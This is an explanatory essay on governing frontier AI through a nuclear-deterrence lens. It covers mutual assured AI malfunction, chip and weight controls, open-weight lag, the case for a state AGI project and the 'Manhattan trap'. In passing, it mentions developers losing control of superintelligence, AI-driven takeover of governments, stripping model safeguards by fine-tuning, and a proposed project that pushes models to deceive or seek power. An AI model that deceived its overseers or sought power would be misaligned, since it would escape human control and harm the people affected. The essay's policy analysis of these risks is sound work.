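# Governing frontier AI by deterrence: state control, secrecy and the comparison with nuclear weapons

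## What nuclear deterrence rests on, and what frontier AI is made of

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. Some strategists argue that governments should handle these systems roughly as they have handled nuclear weapons, by keeping them secret and under tight state control, and by restraining rival states with threats to disable their projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known proposal for such threats, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

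*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. No state has used one in war since 1945, which helps explain why people compare AI with nuclear weapons. How far that record applies to AI depends on whether AI projects share specific physical features of nuclear forces.

### Denial, punishment and the second strike

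Deterrence means dissuading someone from an action by making its expected cost exceed its expected gain. In the formulation of Schaub (2009), the adversary compares the expected value of defying a threat with that of complying, and the threat works if defiance comes out worse. Call the gain from a successful attack G, the chance of success p, the harm threatened in return C, and the chance that the defender really inflicts it q. Leaving aside whatever the attacker gets by staying at home, the attack looks worthwhile only if

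p × G > q × C

Deterrence by denial works on the left side by making the attack likely to fail, for instance with enough troops on the border to defeat an invasion. Deterrence by punishment works on the right side by threatening harm beyond the contested ground, such as nuclear retaliation or severe sanctions. Most classic studies rate denial as more reliable, according to *Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2021). An attacker can see troops in its path, but may doubt that the defender will carry out a punishment that risks further escalation against the defender, which makes q the weak point in the notation above. All four quantities are also the attacker's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In 1941, Japan's leaders convinced themselves that they could win a war against the United States.

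Nuclear strategy relied on punishment anyway, because neither superpower could count on stopping the other's bombers and missiles. But the forces meant to retaliate can themselves be attacked. Before the Pacific war, the United States stationed B-17 bombers in the Philippines, hoping to deter Japan. The aircraft were lined up for take-off, which made them a vulnerable and tempting target, and Japan struck first, destroying bombers on the ground. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching materials, concludes from this that a threat to retaliate does little to deter an attack if the retaliatory force cannot survive it.

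Strategists therefore distinguish between a first and a second strike. Robert McNamara, then US secretary of defense, defined a first-strike capability in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967) as the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. Strategists normally use the term in this sense, rather than for the mere ability to shoot first. A second strike is retaliation after absorbing such an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had argued that only the ability to strike second deters, and that many of his contemporaries took that ability for granted. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were dispersed to ten separate hardened shelters, the chance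 of one surviving would be about one in a million.

Survival was only one of six hurdles on his list. A retaliatory force has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. An attacker can study all six and exploit the one the force is least able to clear.

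The nuclear triad mainly addresses the hurdle of survival by dividing the weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, so that some survive any attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the United States ended up with three forces largely because each military service wanted part of the arsenal, and the strategic rationale came afterwards. The rationale is still a good one. Missiles in silos respond quickly, but their locations are known. Bombers can leave their bases on warning but must then fly past air defences. Submarines at sea are hard to find. An attacker must solve all of these problems at once, and an official US argument quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2021) is that removing any one leg would let the attacker concentrate on the other two.

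Hiding missiles in submarines cost more than keeping them in silos, but by McNamara's figures it was the cheaper way to buy payload that would survive an attack. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on the 1968 budget, compares the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of missile payload. In the inventory, that payload cost $4.5 million on a silo-based Minuteman II and $14.2 million on a submarine-based Polaris. Counting only payload that would still work after a heavy Soviet attack, the cost rose to $62 million for Minuteman and $31.8 million for Polaris.

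### Mutual assured destruction and the case against defences

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. US officials defined destruction as killing 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and wrecking half of Soviet industry. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, drawing on a book by two former Pentagon analysts, describes this threshold as a judgment by the secretary of defense that others accepted. The Pentagon's analysts estimated that 100 delivered warheads of one megaton each (equivalent to a million tons of TNT) would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. They estimated that 200 would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry.

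By these numbers, a state can lose most of its nuclear force and still deter an attack. In 1967, by McNamara's account, US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each. If a surprise attack destroyed 90 percent of them, about 220 would be left. If all of those reached their targets, they would kill some 50 million people, more than a fifth of the Soviet population, and destroy nearly three-quarters of Soviet industry, which is enough to meet the official yardstick. If half of them failed on the way, the remaining 110 would still kill around 37 million people or more.

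If anything, the estimates are low. *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel, 1986) modelled 100 one-megaton bursts over American targets and estimated up to 56 million deaths when it included the mass fires that the standard blast-based method leaves out. Today's arsenal is smaller. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), a column in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives about 1,770 deployed American warheads. A tenth of that is 177, mostly with yields well below a megaton, so the old casualty figures do not apply directly.

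Besides two large arsenals, MAD requires that each side have a force that would survive a first strike, that each believe the other would use it, and, less intuitively, that neither be able to protect itself from what survives. Suppose one side builds a nationwide missile defence that can stop 200 warheads. It would hardly matter against the rival's full 2,200, but it would stop all but about 20 of the 220 left after a first strike. A modest defence is therefore most useful to the side that attacks first, and a rival who sees one being built has reason to build more missiles or, in a crisis, to fire before losing them. McNamara tried to explain this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused.

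Cost was also an argument against trying to limit the damage from a nuclear attack. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, spent most of a year analysing every programme that might do so, from interceptors to fallout shelters. According to an account in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, his study concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such defence with a larger attack, and for less than the defence would cost.

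The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, put this reasoning into law. As the Department of State (1972) explained to the president, the treaty banned any nationwide missile defence and allowed each country only two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. It also banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile systems, since these could have grown into a national defence. In effect, each government agreed to leave most of its population exposed to nuclear attack. The stated purpose was to curb the race in offensive weapons and lower the risk of nuclear war.

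According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal from the treaty in December 2001, arguing that it stood in the way of defences against terrorists and "rogue states". The treaty lapsed the following June. Neither country has since fielded a defence that could stop the other's full retaliatory force, which suggests that their mutual vulnerability owed much to physics and economics. Still, Freedman, in his introduction to the volume that contains Mazarr's chapter, writes that the superpowers embraced MAD and consolidated it through arms control. MAD resulted partly from the weapons themselves and partly from governments' choice to preserve it.

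### What a frontier AI project consists of

An AI project is a collection of different things, some of which an enemy could bomb and some of which anyone could copy, and no single one of them corresponds to a warhead.

AI chips are specialised processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A small number of factories, above all in Taiwan, make the most advanced ones. Developers install tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in data centres, large buildings with their own power supply and cooling. Chips and data centres together are called compute. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium in the nuclear era because both are scarce inputs that states can track and withhold. The comparison holds in at least one respect, since compute is physical and has a location, draws a lot of electricity and takes time to replace.

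A training run turns compute into a model, which is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. The computers feed the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and adjust the numbers to shrink the error. They repeat this across trillions of words, for weeks or months. In later rounds the model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and the training process reinforces whatever led to good answers. Engineers save the state of the run at intervals, so if a power cut or cyberattack interrupts it, they lose only the work done since the last saved copy, provided that copy is safe.

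Training produces a model's weights, which are numbers stored in a file. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did. Unlike a warhead, weights can be stolen without the owner losing them, because a thief only needs to copy the file. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

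Research ideas are even easier to copy. A better model design or training recipe may fit in a few pages or in somebody's head. Researchers can't be copied, but they can move to another employer or country and take what they know with them.

An attack that destroys 90 percent of a missile force leaves a tenth of it. Destroying 90 percent of a project's chips likewise leaves a tenth of its computing power, which slows the work a great deal. But if an attack destroys nine out of ten copies of the model's weights, the owner still has the whole model.

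The nuclear comparison is driven by fear that such projects might produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One route to it is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers, each generation building the next. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from AI-assisted research, which still involves people and is already routine. They ask readers to imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if all that labour made progress only ten times faster overall, they point out, a decade of development would fit into a year. They are probably wise to assume a speed-up so much smaller than the increase in labour, since experiments need chips and time no matter how many researchers there are. But their example replaces human researchers, the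 one part of the project that nobody could copy, with software that can be copied, so compute becomes the main limit on how many researchers can work.

As of December 2026, companies rather than states build the strongest AI models, and the leading laboratories hold stronger models than they have released. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, contrasts the Manhattan Project, where the state isolated the scientists, with AI, where private firms lead and open publication has driven much of the progress.

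### Control, secrecy and deterrence

People who talk about treating AI "like nuclear weapons" tend to conflate control, secrecy and deterrence. Control concerns who may build and use frontier AI, secrecy concerns who may know of it, and deterrence concerns who is dissuaded from doing what, and by which threat.

State control, secrecy and deterrence can each exist without the others. A government could license a few firms and require them to publish everything, which would be control without secrecy. A company can keep its best model secret without any state involvement. And a state could try to deter a rival by threatening its data centres while leaving its own developers alone.

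Secrecy and deterrence can also conflict. McNamara insisted that a potential aggressor must believe the United States could retaliate, so he listed its forces in a public speech: 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The Navy kept the submarines' locations secret. A state that wants to deter others with its AI capabilities must likewise choose what to reveal, and no state can set out to stop a rival's project without knowing that it exists.

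The action to be deterred differs too. Nuclear deterrence aims to stop a state from using weapons it already has, whereas MAIM aims to stop a state from completing a bid for AI dominance, which means acting before the project is finished. A nuclear test also leaves fallout that other states can detect, but the first superintelligence would leave none. The Modern War Institute recalls how British and American weather aircraft, fitted with paper filters, picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet Union's covert test in Kazakhstan. Even then, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence.

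## Could a government control frontier AI as it controls nuclear weapons?

A government needs some control over the AI projects on its own soil before it can offer to limit them in exchange for a rival doing the same. People who call for "tight control" mean very different things. The mildest form is reporting, where developers must tell the state what they are training and what has gone wrong. Under licensing, anyone who wants to train or release a model above a certain size needs permission. A government with blocking power can stop a particular release. If it takes custody, it holds the weights and decides who may run the model, even if a company trained it. The tightest form is a single state-run project and a ban on all others.

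American nuclear policy has used most of this range. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, was a single state project. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the owner of all fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. In 1954 Congress let private companies build power reactors under licence but kept the weapons in state custody. Treating AI "like nuclear technology" could therefore mean applying the rules for warheads or the much looser rules for power stations. Congress was also writing rules in 1946 for things the government had paid for and already owned, which is not the case with frontier AI.

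### The powers governments hold now

As of December 2026, blocking a model's release is about the most that the law lets authorities do in the United States, the European Union and China, and it doesn't allow that in all three.

The US Congress has not passed a law requiring a licence to train or release a frontier model. The main federal controls apply to exports of advanced chips. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

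Proposals in Washington would go further. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators who test models would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Who has to prove their case matters a good deal when nobody can measure the danger well. Under this draft the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous, whereas a company that wants to run a nuclear reactor has to satisfy the regulator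 that the reactor is safe.

The European Commission has stronger formal powers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the laboratories' internal tests.

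China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, also focus on services offered to the public. A company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator before it offers a service that could sway public opinion. The measures exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China.

These rules mostly apply when a company releases a product. An intelligence recursion could take place inside one company using models it never releases, so a power to block releases would do little to stop it. Governments may also struggle to write better rules in time. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with the pace of AI capabilities.

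### Chips and fissile material

A government that wanted to control AI development would probably begin with chips, since they are scarce and traceable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states monitor chip shipments, keep inventories and equip chips to report their location, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, though computing power comes closest. The objection is strongest on quantity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A skilled designer can use less, but the physics of the chain reaction sets a minimum. Nobody knows the equivalent minimum of computing power for AI, if one exists.

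What researchers have measured is how quickly the requirement falls. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If C is the computation needed today, the amount needed after t months is

C × 2^(−t/8)

Suppose a government requires a licence for any training run above 10^26 operations, the figure in California's law. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, then after four years a developer could match today's threshold model with a sixty-fourth of the computation, about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, without needing a licence or smuggling chips. The eight-month estimate is rough. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, so the reduction over four years could be anywhere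 between elevenfold and nearly eight-hundredfold. The government could keep lowering the threshold, but each time it would have to supervise more companies and universities.

Better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so a developer with a hundred times its rivals' computing power may well stay ahead. Chip controls therefore look better suited to preserving a lead than to keeping a given capability rare. They could help stop a rival state from reaching a strategic monopoly (a lead so large that even nuclear-armed states cannot resist its holder), but they would only delay the spread of models that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

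Nuclear inspectors can also look for suspicious material by measuring uranium enrichment. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while bomb-makers want about 90 percent. Inspectors can't separate civilian from dangerous chips this way, because the same processor can help a student with an essay or help train a frontier model. AI is not a weapon in itself, as AI Frontiers points out, and its most common uses will probably be commercial, or military ones such as decision support. Tight controls on chips would therefore affect a large civilian market, whose customers would object.

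Chips are easier to control than fissile material in one respect. Plutonium from the 1940s is still dangerous, but a leading chip from five years ago is a poor choice for training a frontier model. A state that loses access to new chips therefore falls behind within a few years, however many older chips it has stockpiled.

The history of cryptography may be a better guide than the history of nuclear weapons. Until the 1970s, governments largely controlled advanced code-making in the West. Then university researchers worked out public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets without first sharing a key. British intelligence had discovered it a few years earlier but kept it secret. The American government tried to keep control through export restrictions, but computers became cheap enough for anyone to run the methods, and in 2000 it lifted most of the restrictions. Losing control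 did little harm, because encryption mostly protects people. AI developers also work with ideas that are easy to copy and hardware that keeps getting cheaper, but there is less reason to expect a loss of control over AI to be harmless.

### Data centres, companies and researchers

The data centres used for frontier training are fairly similar to the wartime plants that enriched uranium in Tennessee and produced plutonium in Washington state. Both are large, use a lot of electricity and stay in one place, so a regulator can find a data centre, license it and inspect it. It is harder to know what the computers are doing, because an enrichment plant makes one product, while a data centre may train a model one day and serve customers the next.

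The comparison is weaker for companies. Private firms built much of the American nuclear complex, but they built it for the government. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Frontier AI companies have investors and paying customers around the world, so a state that wanted them to serve it as DuPont did would have to compel them or pay them. Paying them could be expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of US economic output, which would be roughly $120 billion today. Advocates of an AI equivalent talk about computing clusters that cost a trillion dollars.

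Governments have some control over leading AI researchers, since there are few of them and a state can vet them, watch them or keep them from leaving. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists scientists, along with reactors, fuel and centrifuges, among the nuclear assets that other states can fairly easily notice crossing borders. But secrecy rules that suited wartime physicists might drive away AI researchers who can find work elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a large fraction of the top researchers in an American project would have to be Chinese nationals, which would make vetting very awkward.

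Researchers can also refuse to do the work. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues that the Manhattan Project shows scientists have considerable influence and a moral responsibility that comes with it. The history partly supports this. In November 1945, scientists who had built the bomb founded what is now the Federation of American Scientists. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), it holds that technically trained people have an ethical duty over how others apply their work. But the United States had already dropped two bombs by the time it was founded. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, when it had become clear that Germany was not close to building a bomb, and the work went on without him. AI researchers have more bargaining power than Rotblat had because rival employers want to hire them,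 though they may lose it as AI systems take over more of the research.

### Released models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government has almost nothing left to control, because anyone can keep a copy and no authority can recall them all. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on data of their choice. Keeping the weights private doesn't fully prevent this, because some companies let customers fine-tune models that stay on the company's computers.

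The case for a government stopping open releases depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. Hendrycks and colleagues would let technologies that favour defenders spread freely, but they expect AI to favour attackers in at least two areas. A virus can multiply faster than anyone can develop a vaccine, and the operators of power grids and water systems may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. They acknowledge that frequently updated software, such as a web browser, is more resilient. Open models also have benefits, since researchers can study them and small firms can build on them without permission.

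If a government controls only the leading laboratories, it can keep a dangerous capability from the public only until open-weight models catch up. Suppose a laboratory finds in June that its new model could help a novice make a pathogen, and open-weight developers are six months behind. If the government blocks the model's release, the public still gets a comparable one around December, unless the government can also control the open-weight developers. An American law would have trouble doing that because the best open-weight models are now Chinese.

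Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, has measured the lag as the time open models took to match the scores of the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it was about three months on average. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are still some months behind.

These figures probably understate the lag behind the true frontier, because Epoch AI could compare only publicly available models. If a laboratory withholds its strongest model for six months, the real lag is six months longer. Stricter control might lengthen it further, because some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, which they cannot do if nobody outside the laboratory can query the stronger model. But rules that slowed the leading laboratories and not their followers would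 shorten the lag. In either case, control probably delays followers by months, perhaps a year or two, and the delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare. For example, a hospital system could stock up on protective equipment, or a software company could repair flaws that a restricted model had found.

### The case for a state project

Some people think anything short of a state project is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to be running some form of project by 2027 or 2028 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. AGI here means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would pay for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred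 researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think this required formal nationalisation, and said the laboratories' relationship with the Pentagon might look like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's.

He presented this mainly as a forecast, though in December 2026 private companies are still competing to build the strongest models. He also argued that a state project would be better than the alternatives. He assumed that superintelligence would be decisive in war and that a lead of even a few months might settle a conflict, so he thought leaving it to start-ups would be reckless. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he wrote. He thought only a government could protect the weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. A government could also slow down at a dangerous moment and use some of its lead to work on safety, he argued, while competing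 companies would each be afraid to stop first. He thought ordinary regulation would be too slow because officials would face life-or-death choices every week on ambiguous evidence.

His remaining argument is that a company that controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, while democracies already have a tested way of handling that kind of power. The US military has the power to seize control of the country, but laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders prevent it. Private AI companies have nothing comparable. He said their special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably meaning the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

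This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to a chief executive, but a weaker argument for giving it to a president. Generals can refuse illegal orders because a government needs people to carry them out. A government whose AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials would need far fewer people, which would weaken the check he relies on when it mattered most. A state project would need new checks, such as requiring several institutions to approve any major use, and he deferred most of those details.

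Aschenbrenner also acknowledged that governments are often slow and clumsy. The official committee that studied the bomb in 1939 took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research, and later ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. Aschenbrenner used this history to show that governments act late but then decisively. It is also a reason to doubt that a government would manage the weekly emergencies he described.

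In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the same comparison when it called on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, this was the top recommendation of 32. But the proposal would have given the state far less control than the original Manhattan Project did, and in that respect was closer to a large subsidy. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a high priority rating from the Pentagon so that suppliers would serve the project first. It did not ask for state custody of the models or a ban on private ones.

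On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma* (2026), the author Sebastian Mallaby argued that American policymakers have three partly conflicting aims: to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and sustain innovation. He also suggested that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country uses AI most widely across its economy. If he is right, a programme that locked the best models in a secure compound could leave a country behind even if it built the smartest model first. Aschenbrenner argued that civilian uses would follow later, as the Boeing 707 followed Boeing's bombers.

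### The Manhattan trap

A state project would also have to survive its rivals' reaction. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the US government using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing industry, to channel chips into a compound in the American desert. Satellites would easily spot the compound, and it would be vulnerable to attack. They argue that China would not wait while the United States either acquired the means to dictate terms or lost control of the AI it had built.

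The objection largely applies to private projects too. Private data centres are just as visible from space, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". A state project adds a declared national goal, and Chinese planners would find it hard to dismiss a programme that Congress had funded specifically to win a race against them. Much of the case for MAIM depends on a separate question, whether an attack on the compound would work.

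Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But with an advantage that large at stake, a rival facing defeat has reason to start a war before the race ends. Haste also raises the chance that the developers lose control of their own system. And a government that wins the race holds power that its own democratic institutions may not be able to restrain.

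They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise of restraint. In a trust dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and a side has reason to race only if it expects the other to.

An example with invented scores shows how much depends on this. Suppose a country gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Let p be its estimate of the chance that the other side holds back. Restraint is then the better choice if

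4p > 3p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above one half. Now suppose the country's leaders believe they could win alone without a war or an accident, and score that outcome at 5. The right side becomes 5p + (1 − p), which is larger than 4p for every possible p, and they race even if they are certain that the other side won't.

The conclusion of *The Manhattan Trap* depends on how leaders judge the dangers of winning an AI race. A government confident that it could avoid those dangers could rationally reject the conclusion, but it would need to be very confident. Before the first nuclear test, some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead only because calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues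 fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control to avoid coming second.

The size of p also matters, and the evidence on it favours restraint. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it. The Manhattan Project began partly as a race against a German bomb programme that turned out to be far behind. But AI progress is much harder to track than missile numbers, as Rendall and colleagues also note, so neither government can be very sure what the other is doing.

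### What nuclear history can teach

By 2026 the comparison with nuclear weapons had become common enough that specialists in nuclear policy were objecting to it. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that one survey found at least fifty other analogies for AI, but that the nuclear one seems to have become dominant. She thinks the debate has neglected command and control, safety, and the effects of talking about a new Manhattan Project. She wants to give the US government time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a crash programme to build it first would reduce both.

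Gibbons does find one useful parallel. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of a few AI companies likewise decide on their own whether to release a model that could eventually contribute to large-scale harm. Both arrangements worry people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans say in polls that they are uncomfortable with the present rule, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch. This complicates Aschenbrenner's case for a state chain of command, because the American chain of command for nuclear weapons ends in one person.

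Unlike a nuclear launch, which kills people directly and within the hour, a released AI model does its damage later, through people who choose to misuse it. Gibbons cites two writers in Foreign Affairs who argue that nothing in the nuclear world compares with publicly releasing a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. No nuclear state has had to decide whether to give its weapons to everybody, so eighty years of nuclear experience offer little guidance on whether to release a model, which may be the most frequent decision in AI policy.

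The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that people facing an uncertain future look for historical parallels and tend to pick ones that ended well. The nuclear arms race is a comforting parallel because the superpowers managed it. This is a fair warning, because if deterrence had failed during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, people would not now be studying it for lessons about AI.

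Those who defend applying nuclear lessons to AI mostly draw on how people have managed dangerous technologies, without claiming that a model resembles a bomb. Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, takes from nuclear policy the principle that humans must remain accountable. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, wants AI companies to learn from the nuclear industry. One example worth copying is the joint body that American reactor operators set up after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station to inspect one another's plants and share what they learned from mishaps. AI companies could set up a similar body now, without first settling whether superintelligence is like a hydrogen bomb.

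The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* defends the Manhattan Project label but admits that the analogy is imperfect. It proposes a project to study how powerful systems fail, in data centres with no connection to outside networks, where researchers could push models to the point of deceiving people or seeking power. It uses the label to contrast this work with calls to pause research. Such a project would need state support and secure buildings but not a monopoly, and a rival would have less reason to fear it than a race for superintelligence. However, a rival might not be able to tell the two apart, because the project would need to have the most dangerous models in order to test them.

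The Foundation for American Innovation, which defends the analogy, agrees with its critics that governance should begin at home. It wants the United States to build its own framework before an international one, and notes that the IAEA grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, an American plan for international control of atomic energy that came out of the Manhattan Project. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) discuss what nuclear governance can teach and conclude that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task. Nuclear governance did develop in that order. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The IAEA opened eleven years later, in 1957, by which time the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb too.

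## Secrecy as protection and secrecy as deterrent

The American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, partly because Soviet spies had copied the design of the bomb. People who want to keep frontier AI secret often have this history in mind, and by secrecy they mean protection, or keeping a model's weights and the methods behind it from thieves. A government or company might instead practise concealment, hiding that it has a capability at all, or ambiguity, letting rivals know that it has a capability while leaving them unsure how good it is.

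Protecting a model is different from concealing its existence. A company can guard a model's weights while openly selling access to it, and a laboratory can tell nobody about a new model but keep it on a badly defended server. The difference matters greatly for deterrence, because a state can guard a weapon's design without weakening the threat the weapon poses, but it cannot deter anyone with a weapon nobody knows about. Israel relies on ambiguity, since it has never publicly acknowledged its nuclear weapons although hardly anyone doubts that they exist.

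### Revealing and concealing

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The Soviets have not told anyone about it, so it fails to prevent the attack. Something similar had happened during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when US Navy ships dropped practice depth charges and grenades to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Navy assumed that submarines of this type carried no nuclear weapons, but B-59 had a nuclear torpedo. Its captain thought he was under attack and wanted to prepare the torpedo for launch, until a senior officer on board talked him out of it.

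*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) is about capabilities that stop working once the adversary learns of them, unlike the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which would have worked just as well if the Soviets had announced it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring later gave the secret away, the Soviets responded, and the Americans needed years to recover some of what they had lost. A government with such a capability can hide it and get no deterrence from it, or demonstrate it and risk losing it. It can also claim to have the capability without offering proof, but the adversary may not believe the claim.

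Green and Long say that officials deciding whether to reveal a capability should ask how unique it is and how easily the adversary could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly cheaply, so it made sense to keep the programme secret. In 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted their radio traffic. This disclosure was less risky because other sources could supply similar intelligence and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul of its communications.

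Deception sometimes avoids the trade-off. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false information about how. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter the aircraft.

Suppose an unreleased AI model is good at finding software flaws, and its owner has used it to compile a list of flaws in a rival's military networks. The list resembles CANOPY WING, because the rival can repair the flaws as soon as it learns of them. The model would keep more of its value if revealed, because the rival can't repair every flaw the model might find. The rival could still start hardening its systems, or try to build a similar model, steal the weights or sabotage the project. An owner who wants to deter a rival would therefore do better to reveal the model than the list.

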